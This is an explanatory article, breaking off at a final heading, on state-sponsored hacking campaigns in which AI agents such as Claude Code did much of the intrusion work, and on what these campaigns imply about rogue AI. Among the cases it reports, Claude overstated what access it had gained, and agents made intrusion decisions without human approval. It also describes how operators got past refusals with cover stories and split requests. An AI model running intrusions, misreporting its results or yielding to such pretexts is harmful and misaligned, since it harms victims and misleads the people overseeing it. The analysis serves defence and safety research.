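# State hacking campaigns run largely by AI agents, and what they show about rogue AI

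## State hacking groups, AI agents and the comparison with rogue AI

Governments employ hackers to spy on one another, steal money and technology, and prepare sabotage. Since 2024, AI developers and security firms have reported that some of these hackers use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first the hackers used them as assistants, to explain a software flaw or repair code. Then Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation, detected that September, in which the company's model Claude did most of the hands-on work for a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. More cases came to light in 2026.

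These campaigns interest both defenders, who want to stop them, and researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control. A long intrusion requires several of the abilities that an AI would need to survive with nobody commanding it, so these researchers want to know what they can learn from the campaigns about such a system.

### Hacking groups that persist

Security researchers call a skilled, well-funded hacking group an advanced persistent threat, or APT. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that pursues the same objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. The adversary typically wants to steal information, undermine an organisation's work, or get into position to do either later. The definition does not mention governments, but the groups that fit it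 usually have ties to one.

The Chinese group Volt Typhoon illustrates how persistent hackers can be. It hid its traffic behind a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, mostly routers in homes and small offices. In December 2023 the FBI removed hundreds of the routers from the botnet. The hackers tried to rebuild it within weeks, according to SC Media's *Volt Typhoon fails to revive botnet after FBI takedown*, but failed because researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the network company Lumen, blocked the connections between the routers and the group's servers. But by August 2024, SecurityWeek reported, the group was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that internet providers use, and in September its botnet reappeared.

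A sister network called JDY, used for scouting, survived the takedown and grew. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports about 650 devices in January 2024 and more than 1,500 by June 2026. The network had expanded from two models of Cisco router to equipment from at least seven manufacturers.

### The stages of an intrusion

Hackers begin an operation by choosing targets, such as a ministry or a chipmaker. They then carry out reconnaissance, collecting information to plan the attack, such as which of the target's machines face the internet and what software they run. To first get in, they may exploit a flaw in exposed software, use a stolen password or send an email that fools an employee.

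The first computer intruders get into is rarely the one they want, so they explore the network, steal more account names and passwords, gain higher permissions and move from computer to computer. They may repeat this cycle many times. When they find valuable data, they collect it and send it out of the network ("exfiltration"). Throughout the intrusion, they protect their access by creating more than one way back in and trying to pass for ordinary users. Some also alter or destroy data.

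MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue that sorts intruders' behaviour into fifteen "tactics", each a short-term aim such as getting in or hiding. The list starts with reconnaissance and the gathering of resources and ends with theft or damage. It leaves out choosing whom to attack and reading the stolen files, which is reasonable for a catalogue of what intruders do to networks. But when someone reports that an AI did a certain share of the *tactical work*, meaning the hands-on steps of an intrusion, that share doesn't cover the decisions made before and after those steps.

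### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can describe how to scan a server but cannot scan one. To turn it into an AI agent, a programmer uses software to connect it to tools. The model receives a goal and a list of available tools, and its output may contain a request to use one, for example to run a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model, which uses the result to choose the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey on which more than 100 experts advised, calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

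A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and each new session starts blank. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates the active conversation from stores that last for one session and stores that outlast it. The last kind matters most for an intrusion that goes on for weeks. This *campaign memory* holds files on targets, working passwords and unfinished tasks, so that a new session can continue the work.

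Scaffolding can also divide the work among several agents. An *orchestrator*, which may be a model or an ordinary program, splits up the operation and hands the parts to *subagents*, so that one maps a network while another sorts documents. Whoever builds the system decides when humans are involved. The system stops at an *approval gate* until a human permits the next step. An *unattended task* runs on a schedule or in a loop with nobody present.

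Ordinary malware can also look adaptive. The program on JDY's hijacked devices fetched its tasks from a central server, scanned the listed addresses, sent back the results and started again, until the server sent an exit command. It used a fast scanning method on devices where it had full privileges and a slower one on the rest. But its programmers had written both methods beforehand, and the program had no instructions for situations they had not foreseen. An agent that runs into an unfamiliar error message can read it and try something else, including something that nobody wrote down in advance. It can also misread the message and waste time. Bengio and colleagues report that agents in early 2026 still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors.

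Some experimental malware falls between the two. It queries a language model while it runs to generate code that antivirus software will miss. Bengio and colleagues point out that this malware stops working once the *model provider*, the company that runs the model on its own servers, suspends the attacker's account. A hacking agent has the same weakness unless its operators use an *open-weight model*, whose files they can download and run without the developer's permission.

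### Rogue AI and the comparison

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they can no longer direct or shut down. A chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards meets only the first condition, because its developer can still switch it off. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, counts even this as technically a "loss of control". A state's hacking agent may be very hard for its victims to stop, but it is not rogue, because it is doing what its operators want. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

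How close AI systems are to this is disputed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected robustness to rise substantially within months.

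The computer worm is the old example of software out of control. The Morris worm of 1988 spread through thousands of machines with nobody directing it. But a worm can use only the methods its author built into it. Once administrators have closed the holes it uses, it can no longer spread, and it has no goal to pursue by other means. A hacking group that loses servers, accounts and tools works out what went wrong, replaces them and returns to its targets. JDY has elements of both. The program on its devices scanned for weak points but did not itself break in, so the ability to recruit new kinds of equipment lay elsewhere, presumably with the people who run the network.

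To last, a rogue AI would have to resemble a state hacking group. Defenders would be trying to remove it, and it would have to adapt, recover from losses and keep its goals. A campaign in which AI agents do most of a group's work falls between the two, because software provides some of the abilities that make the group durable and people provide the rest. Researchers can therefore examine such a campaign to see which of these abilities software now provides.

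People disagree about how much these campaigns show about rogue AI, partly because the agents worked for humans who wanted them to succeed. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: the AI must be capable enough, be inclined to use its capabilities harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Agents that follow a state's orders are evidence mainly about capability.

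### Seven jobs that keep a campaign going

Seven jobs make up a hacking campaign, from the first decision to the return after a setback. For each job, we can ask whether a human did it, an agent did it, or nobody can tell.

1. Choosing targets. Someone decides which organisations are worth the effort and what to look for inside them. State hackers often get this from an intelligence service. A rogue AI would have to supply it.
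2. Obtaining models and infrastructure, which means accounts with a model provider, or an open-weight model and hardware to run it on, plus the servers and hijacked devices that carry the traffic. Much of this costs money and some of it requires proof of identity. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks that stand between a customer and rented cloud computers.
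3. Building and repairing the workflow: writing the scaffolding, connecting the tools, and fixing the system when a tool breaks or the model refuses a request.
4. Approving risky steps, such as an action that might alert the victim or cause damage that the sponsor does not want.
5. Checking results. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, notes that in the September 2025 campaign the model regularly claimed access that it did not have, and that humans had to find out which passwords actually worked.
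6. Using what was stolen. Documents are worth something to a government only if somebody reads them and acts on them, and stolen money has to reach an account from which the thieves can spend it.
7. Recovering after disruption, when a provider has banned the accounts, the police have taken the servers, or defenders have learned to recognise the tools.

Some of these jobs matter more than others in the comparison with rogue AI. Getting through a well-defended network shows an agent's skill, but replacing a lost account within days, without a human buying the new one, shows an ability that a rogue AI could hardly do without. If a human does one of the seven jobs, that doesn't necessarily mean an agent couldn't, since operators sometimes keep jobs they could have handed over.

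### Who can see what

Nearly all public knowledge of these campaigns comes from companies, and what a company can see depends on where it stands.

A model provider can read the operators' instructions, the model's output and the tool results returned to the model, so it is best placed to judge how often a human stepped in. Anthropic has a team dedicated to investigating this sort of misuse. But if the output includes a claim that the model has taken over a server, the logs contain only that claim, and confirming it requires evidence from the victim. The logs omit anything the operators did away from the model. Operators can also split the work into harmless-looking pieces. According to Irregular, the September 2025 campaign reached Anthropic as thousands of small, plausible security tasks, and the pattern was visible only in their sequence over time. If the group had spread the work over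 several providers, each would have held only a fragment. Another problem is that the provider is reporting on its own product, from logs that outsiders can seldom check.

A security firm that a victim calls in for *incident response* works from the victim's side, using its logs and any tools the intruders left behind. The firm can establish which machines the intruders reached and often what they took. It is much harder to tell whether a person or a model issued the commands, because the activity can look like that of a busy engineer on the staff. Investigators have to rely on indirect signs, such as commands issued faster than anyone could type, and these are little help in working out who picked the target or approved a step.

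The attackers' server can be the richest source of evidence, whether the police seize it or the attackers leave it open by mistake. It may hold the scaffolding, the agents' standing instructions, the campaign memory and the timetable of unattended tasks. It may also hold traces of work sent to several providers, or to an open-weight model whose use no provider could have logged. But it is a record of only one machine at one moment, and people probably read the stolen documents elsewhere. The timetable shows that someone meant a task to run unattended, but investigators need session logs to show that it ran and the victim's records to show that it worked.

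Because network operators can see traffic, Black Lotus Labs could count JDY's devices and establish that most of the addresses they scanned belonged to the US military and associated entities. It could infer from this what JDY's operators cared about, but not who had set that priority.

Google is unusual in having several of these sources of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) drew its May report from the incident response work of Google's subsidiary Mandiant, from Google's model Gemini and from its own research. A later edition, summarised by CyberInsider, drew on a similar mix and could time one criminal operation, in which an attacker used a team of agents to build and launch a large theft of login credentials in less than six hours.

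*Attribution* is the judgment of who is behind an operation, and careful analysts state how confident they are in it. Hijacked routers hide an operator's location. Working hours, language and choice of victims may point to a country, but a competent group can fake them. Separately, Bengio and colleagues note that incident and threat reports rarely allow anyone to say with confidence that AI caused a rise in attacks.

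The known cases are also not a representative sample. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware works outside any provider's oversight, and is discovered only if a victim notices or a server leaks. The public record therefore overrepresents operators who were careless or whose provider was monitoring them. Nobody knows how many other campaigns there have been, or whether agents did a larger or smaller share of the work in them.

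## 2024 to mid-2025: language models as assistants to state hackers

Before September 2025, almost every public report of state hackers using a language model described someone typing questions into a chatbot and deciding what to do with the answers. GPT-4 and its contemporaries were far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the hackers' modest results are little evidence of what agents can do now. But the AI companies' reports do show what hacking groups wanted from a model and which parts of the work they kept for themselves, a division that had begun to change by August 2025.

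### The February 2024 disclosure

OpenAI began reporting such cases in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). It had closed the accounts of five hacking groups tied to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. Microsoft, which tracks about 160 state groups, had recognised the hackers' infrastructure and told OpenAI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles the five groups. Microsoft gives each state group a two-word name whose second word stands for a country, so "Typhoon" in Volt Typhoon means China.

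- Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit that other firms call APT28 or Fancy Bear, researched satellite communications and radar imaging, possibly for the war in Ukraine. It also wanted help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that poses as universities and charities to draw out experts on North Korea, looked for experts and think tanks to approach. It drafted text for phishing (deceptive emails) and asked about published software flaws.
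- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, used the models to write phishing emails. One purported to come from a development agency, and another was meant to lure prominent feminists to a website that the group had built. The group also asked how malware could avoid detection.
- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and asked about commands of the sort that intruders need once they are inside a network.
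- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, has a history of targeting US defence contractors. It translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, much as people use a search engine. When it requested code that looked malicious, the model refused.

OpenAI concluded that its models gave such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could do with public tools without AI. Outside experts who tested GPT-4 for the company had reached the same conclusion. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Both companies had an interest in this conclusion, since Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI (The Record, *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups*). The investigation also started from infrastructure that Microsoft already knew about, so it could easily have missed a group using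 new servers.

### What Gemini's users wanted, and what it refused

Google, a competitor, came to much the same view a year later, although it too was judging its own product. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined what known state groups had typed into the web version of the company's Gemini model. It found groups from more than 20 countries, including over 20 groups backed by China, over 10 by Iran, nine by North Korea and three by Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, APT42, which specializes in phishing, accounted for more than 30 percent of the Iranian use.

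Most requests were for help with code, explanations of published flaws, translation, or background on possible targets. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. One Chinese group asked how to install an email plug-in silently on every computer in a network, a question that makes sense only for someone who has got into the network or expects to. A North Korean group had already tried to hack some of the organisations it asked about, so the model had not picked those targets.

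Gemini turned down many of the openly malicious requests. One group pasted in a publicly available *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and then asked for a program to flood a website with traffic. Gemini refused and the group gave up. Other users failed to get help with stealing data from the Chrome browser, phishing Gmail users or getting round Google's account checks. None of them tried much beyond copying public jailbreaks, rephrasing a request or sending it again.

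Some groups later became better at getting around refusals. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a Chinese group that asked Gemini for weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. Gemini refused, but helped when the group claimed to be playing in a *capture-the-flag* contest, a hacking competition held for practice. The group then used the same story when asking for help with phishing and breaking into other software. An Iranian group posed as students working on a final project. Such requests would be harmless if the story were true, which makes them hard for a provider to screen out.

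In January, Google had found no sign that state groups were gaining new capabilities. It likened the benefit for skilled hackers to that of existing attack toolkits, and found that nearly all of them were using the model to speed up their own work rather than instructing an agent. But the analysts had looked only at the web application, where a person types the prompts, so they were unlikely to find a group that had connected a model to tools. They also saw little use by Russian groups and could not explain why. Google suggested that these groups might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, running models on their own machines, or using another Western company's model.

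The verdict of "nothing new" is now out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group said language models had become essential tools for state groups by late 2025, at least for technical research, targeting and phishing. Google has since reported that an attacker had a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes AI helped develop the exploit.

### OpenAI's cases, October 2024 to June 2025

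OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) covers the company's investigations of three more hacking groups. SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected was Chinese, had emailed malware to OpenAI employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The company's filters blocked the emails to work addresses. Investigators then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. Their users had asked how to get into a car manufacturer's systems and how to name attachments so that filters would let them through.

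CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group known for attacks on water systems and other industrial equipment, asked a language model for default passwords and for lists of electricity companies in Jordan. Another Iranian group, STORM-0817, used one to debug Android spyware and to work on a tool for collecting details of Instagram users' followers. It apparently tested the tool on a journalist who had criticised the Iranian government.

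OpenAI again judged that the groups had received nothing they could not have found elsewhere. It observed that hackers mostly used its models in the middle of an operation, after they had obtained email accounts and internet access but before they released any malware. In all three cases OpenAI was acting on an outside tip, although it could read everything users typed into its models. A tip also led it to the North Korean accounts described in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), which it published that February. The users of those accounts wanted help with phishing cryptocurrency traders and with guessing passwords for remote access to computers.

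Hackers who asked a hosted model for help risked exposing their operations, because the provider saw whatever they pasted in. STORM-0817's code contained the address of a server it used for tests. The North Koreans revealed the web addresses of malware that security firms did not yet know about, and OpenAI passed these on so that antivirus products could detect the malware. According to Google's November report, an Iranian group asked Gemini to fix a script that contained the address of its control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

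Some hackers took precautions against detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware author who opened a new account for each small improvement to the code and then abandoned the account. OpenAI still caught the author, whom it did not tie to a state. The same report describes users on infrastructure related to two Chinese groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, who wanted help setting up DeepSeek, an open-weight model, on their own machines, where no provider could monitor them.

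One user in this Chinese cluster was researching how to give a model the results of a network scan, have it write the next commands, and keep returning their output so that it could write more. This loop turns a language model into an agent. OpenAI classed the work as research and did not report that anyone had used it on a victim.

Even in October 2025, OpenAI found that hackers were increasingly adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new workflows around it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI in new report* (2025). Anthropic had already detected a state campaign built around an AI agent but had not yet disclosed it.

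### PROMPTSTEAL: a model inside the malware

In June 2025 Google identified the first malware it had seen querying a language model during a live operation. APT28, the Russian unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was using it against Ukraine. Google named the malware PROMPTSTEAL. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, had reported it as LAMEHUG.

PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. While the victim typed in descriptions of pictures, the malware sent a separate prompt through the hosting platform Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned a line of Windows commands, and the malware ran them and sent what it collected to the hackers' server. This confirmed, for APT28, Google's guess in January that Russian groups were using AI other than the American chatbots.

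The model decided very little. Google published two of the prompts, one requesting commands to record details of the computer and its network, and the other requesting commands to copy documents from the user's main folders. The hackers had already fixed what to collect, where to look for it and where to store it, so the model chose only the wording of the commands. The malware then ran them "blindly", as Google put it, and by Google's account the results went to the hackers and not back to the model. The model therefore could not correct a command that failed, which is another reason not to count PROMPTSTEAL as an agent.

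A competent programmer could have written the same commands in a few minutes. APT28 probably used a model because antivirus software scanning the file would not find the commands there, and because their wording could vary from one victim to the next. This made APT28 dependent on Hugging Face and on access tokens that Google thinks were probably stolen, although the group could have run Qwen, an open-weight model, itself.

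PROMPTFLUX, another program in Google's November report, seems much closer to software that can maintain itself, but it was an unfinished experiment, probably by criminals. It was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection by antivirus software, with one version doing so every hour, and it tried to copy itself to other drives. In the main version, the author had switched off the rewriting function, and Google judged that the program could not compromise a device. It also relied on an access key written into its code, so Google could cut it off from the model.

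### Two cases from August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes one of the most extensive uses of an assistant by state hackers in this period. Over nine months, a hacker or group used Claude in operations against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Anthropic thought the operator was Chinese, based on the language, methods and choice of targets. Claude helped to write scanning tools, improve password cracking and gain higher permissions. It also analysed the scan results and helped plan how to move through the networks. The operator appears to have got into major telecommunications companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture.

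Anthropic counted uses of Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics that MITRE's catalogue then listed. This count measures breadth, since a single question about hiding files would be enough to include a tactic. Anthropic did not estimate how much of the campaign would have failed without Claude. The campaign's length is more informative than the count. Anthropic's investigators found the operator through a manual search for suspicious activity, and the company built automatic detection for this kind of use afterwards.

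The other case, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, was criminal. Within about a month, someone used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from, by Anthropic's count, at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

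Claude Code runs commands itself and reads the results. It scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to connect to their office networks and identified the vulnerable ones. Inside the networks, it located important servers, extracted passwords and copied data. When antivirus software detected a disguised tool, Claude Code tried other disguises. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's figures and the regulations that victim might have broken.

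The operator had given the agent a file of standing instructions, which it read at the start of every session. The file contained a false story about authorised security testing, the operator's preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic said the file was only a guide and that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, went further in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

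That seems too strong. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic describes "real-time assistance" during live intrusions, which implies that a person was there to receive it. In a simulated example of the agent's notes, the operator supplies the access details for a victim and tells the agent to find high-value systems, then move on to the next victim. The operator also switches off confirmations, which make Claude Code wait for approval before acting. GTG-2002 is good evidence that an agent could do the hands-on work, but Anthropic did not count how often the human stepped in, so the case is weak evidence about how long the agent could go on alone.

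### The seven jobs by August 2025

The table sorts these cases by the seven jobs of a campaign. The middle column covers the state groups. The entries for GTG-2002 come only from Anthropic's account.

| Job | State groups, 2024 to mid-2025 | GTG-2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People, with background research from models | A human ranked the kinds of target; the agent's scans showed who was vulnerable |
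| Obtaining models and infrastructure | People, some of whom asked models about free hosting | Presumably the human |
| Building and repairing the workflow | People, with a great deal of help on code | The human wrote the instructions; the agent built and repaired tools |
| Approving risky steps | People, who ran the commands themselves; PROMPTSTEAL had no approval step | Apparently nobody, for many steps |
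| Checking results | People | Unclear; the agent wrote its own progress reports |
| Using what was stolen | People, with some help from models | The agent priced the data and wrote the demands; Anthropic did not report who would collect the money |
| Recovering after disruption | People | No recovery reported after Anthropic banned the accounts |

In the chatbot cases, a person did the job of the scaffolding. For example, when the Russian-speaking author's malware crashed, the author pasted the error report and code into ChatGPT and applied any fix by hand. This was slow, but somebody looked at each step before it happened. Claude Code passed results back to the model automatically, so one operator could work on many victims in a month, and a person approved steps only if the operator chose to keep that check.

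AI had also taken on more of the analysis of stolen data. APT42 had tried to use Gemini to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about sensitive personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled, but a person would still have had to ask the questions. In GTG-2002, the agent itself searched the stolen data for whatever would frighten the victim most.

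Some of the difference comes from the different aims of spies and extortionists. An extortionist can attack whichever victims a scan turns up, and will reveal the break-in anyway by demanding a ransom. A spy has to get into particular organisations and stay hidden there, so letting an agent run commands unchecked is riskier. As of August 2025, no provider had publicly reported a state group doing so.

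People still had to obtain accounts and replace banned ones, and more automated operations were easier to stop by banning their accounts. In October 2024 a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job interviews opened four accounts with Anthropic. Automatic checks banned two of them immediately, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. Its campaign continued with new malware and, by outside researchers' count, more than 140 victims. The group may have used other companies' models, but it clearly did not need Claude. By contrast, when Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-2002, this removed the agent that had been scanning the networks, stealing the data and writing the ransom notes.

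## The September 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after publishing its account of GTG-2002, Anthropic detected another group using Claude Code to break into networks. This group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, was engaged in espionage rather than extortion. It had connected Claude Code to hacking tools and to a program that tracked the whole campaign. An operator could enter a target, leave the agents to work for hours, and return to approve the next step.

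In its report, Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though outside experts have questioned the figure. Anthropic also says in the report that humans were "very much still in the loop" in GTG-2002. Klein had made a stronger claim in August, that the agent ran that operation from start to finish.

### Targets and attribution

GTG-1002 tried to break into roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not name the victims. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). *Mapping AI-enabled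 cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, disclosed that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country.

The failures are hard to interpret because Anthropic has not said how many attempts defenders blocked, how many failed because of the agents' mistakes, and how many ended only because it shut the operation down. An intelligence service might in any case be satisfied with a few good break-ins out of 30 if they took little staff time.

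Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Graham told the committee that this attribution rested partly on technical evidence from the network of relays that the operators used to hide their connections to Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups. He also thought the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

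Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose, so outsiders cannot test the attribution properly. The infrastructure is probably the strongest of the published clues, since even genuine office hours would not show who employed the operators. MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". China rejected the accusation. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he did not know of the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

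Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something in-house. She suggested they might have wanted to be caught, to send Washington a message. Graham told Congress that the group used an American model because American models were the best, which he credited to US restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic supports those restrictions. Graham's explanation for the choice of model seems more likely than Saade's, because the operators disguised their traffic and spread the work over many accounts, which suggests they were trying to avoid notice.

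### The parts of the system

Claude Code ran on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing software, according to Guru and colleagues. As the orchestrator, Claude broke attacks into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server, trying a password or extracting data, and subagents that also ran on Claude carried them out. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

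Dividing the work let the agents attack several targets at once and hid what they were doing. A subagent asked to check whether a password works cannot tell that someone stole it. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had also set up a network of many accounts, with separate instances of Claude working on parts of the attacks against different targets. An Anthropic employee who looked at a single account would have seen only some of those parts.

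The agents used their tools through *tool servers*, programs that let a model operate other software. These followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections. Anthropic lists several specialised servers that let the agents run commands on remote testing machines, operate a web browser, analyse code, test possible weaknesses and confirm that an exploit had worked. Most of the software behind them was open source and familiar to any professional security tester, including network scanners and password crackers. The group relied very little on its own malware.

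The last part was a layer of control software outside the model. It stored the state of each attack, managed the move from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Anthropic's report is a little unclear about how this software and Claude divided the work of orchestration. It describes Claude as the system that split attacks into tasks, and then as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system. Both descriptions could be right if Claude planned the work within each phase while the control software kept the phases in order. In that case, the campaign would have depended on ordinary software rather than the model for its continuity from one day to the next.

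Klein told CyberScoop that building this framework was the hardest part of the operation, and that people had to do it. Once it existed, an operator only had to enter a target and click a button. Because the group used ordinary tools, Anthropic concluded that hackers with less skill and less money might now be able to run large attacks. But although the tools were free, Klein's account suggests that it took skilled people to put them together. That work has since become easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of the scaffolding.

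### From a target's name to stolen data

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, humans chose the targets and entered them into the framework, with minimal help from Claude. This phase had no approval gate because the human's own decision started the work.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, the agents examined several targets in parallel and kept information on each one separate. They catalogued internet-facing systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions they also mapped the internal network and identified valuable systems such as databases, so reconnaissance evidently continued after the break-in. Humans set the direction and then let the agents work on their own, but the agents needed human approval to move past this phase. Klein explained that Claude returned a list of what it had found and did not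 test the target's defences until a human had reviewed the list.

In the third phase, the agents looked for a usable flaw. In Anthropic's worked example, they scanned a target, listed its services and found a flaw that could make one of its servers send requests on an outsider's behalf. They researched the flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code would work and produced a report. A human read the report and approved the break-in. The agents then used the exploit to get into the network and began exploring the services inside. The agents worked for one to four hours, and the human for two to ten minutes.

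The agents had already scanned the target and, it seems, sent test requests to it before they asked the human for approval. Alert defenders could have noticed either. The human therefore controlled whether the group broke in, but had less control over whether the victim noticed the attempt.

Once they had permission, the agents began the fourth phase. They extracted passwords and other credentials from the systems they had reached, worked out what each one opened, and used them to move through the network. Humans had to authorise the use of stolen credentials to reach more systems, and they gave separate permission for particularly sensitive systems. Within those limits, the agents decided where to go next.

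The agents had the most freedom in the fifth phase, collecting data. At one technology company, they searched databases for proprietary information and sorted what they found by its value as intelligence. In Anthropic's second worked example, the agents logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and scrambled passwords, and identified the accounts with the most privileges. They then created their own account as a back door, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. A human stepped in only at the end, to review the findings and approve what to exfiltrate. The agents worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes.

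It is unclear what the human was still deciding at that point. In Anthropic's example, the agents download everything to a "local system" before the approval. If this was the operators' own machine, the data had already left the victim's network and the human was only choosing what to keep. If it was a machine inside the victim's network, the approval came before the theft. MITRE ATT&CK describes the agents as storing data on local systems before exfiltration, which fits the second reading better. On either reading, the agents had already created the back door, which defenders might have spotted and which would outlast the session. The example shows no separate approval for that step.

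The sixth phase was documentation, which the agents carried out throughout the campaign. They did not need human approval for it and, according to Anthropic, had no human help.

### How much attention the gates took

Anthropic estimates that humans had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign against a target. Some of these interventions were as short as "yes, continue" or "don't continue", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. At other times, the operators told Claude that something did not look right and asked if it was sure.

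In the two worked examples, the agents spent between 18 and 30 times as long as the human, if we match the shortest agent time with the shortest human time and the longest with the longest. The human figure covers only the time spent at approval points. It excludes building the framework and anything the operators did away from Claude, such as reading the stolen data or discussing with colleagues whether a target was worth the risk. Anthropic also chose the examples and does not present them as averages.

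Brief messages can convey important decisions. A person who types "yes, continue" before a break-in accepts the risk of discovery on behalf of a government, a responsibility the agents could not take. But with only two minutes to evaluate up to four hours of an agent's work, the operator would have had to rely mostly on the agent's own summary.

The agents also worked too fast for a human to read each command before it ran. At the peak they made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published a speed of thousands of requests per second, then corrected it the next day. The operators therefore depended on the gates to stop the agents from doing something foolish.

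In testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human. The comparison is useful for understanding how the operators spent their time, but a manager could normally expect a human team, unlike Claude, to notice when it had made something up.

### Campaign memory and the handover to other teams

The agents kept notes in structured text files, recording the services they had found, the credentials and data they had stolen, the methods they had used and how far each attack had got. These files and the campaign state held by the control software made up the campaign's memory.

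Anthropic found that Claude kept track of an operation across sessions spread over several days, without the operators having to reconstruct its progress by hand. For example, if a session ended after the agents had found a working password but before they had tried it on a database, the next session could receive the password, the map of the network and the list of unfinished jobs, and continue from there.

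The same notes let one human operator take over from another without a long briefing and helped the group plan its next moves. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals. The company does not describe this evidence or say whether the other teams used AI. They may have been human spies working without AI who received a network map, passwords and a back door.

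This arrangement resembles a large hacking organisation, in which one team breaks in and another maintains long-term access. As far as Anthropic could see, Claude broke in, collected data and wrote the handover notes. The campaign therefore provides little evidence about whether agents could have kept access to a network for months, though Anthropic did observe them resuming work after days.

### What the agents made up

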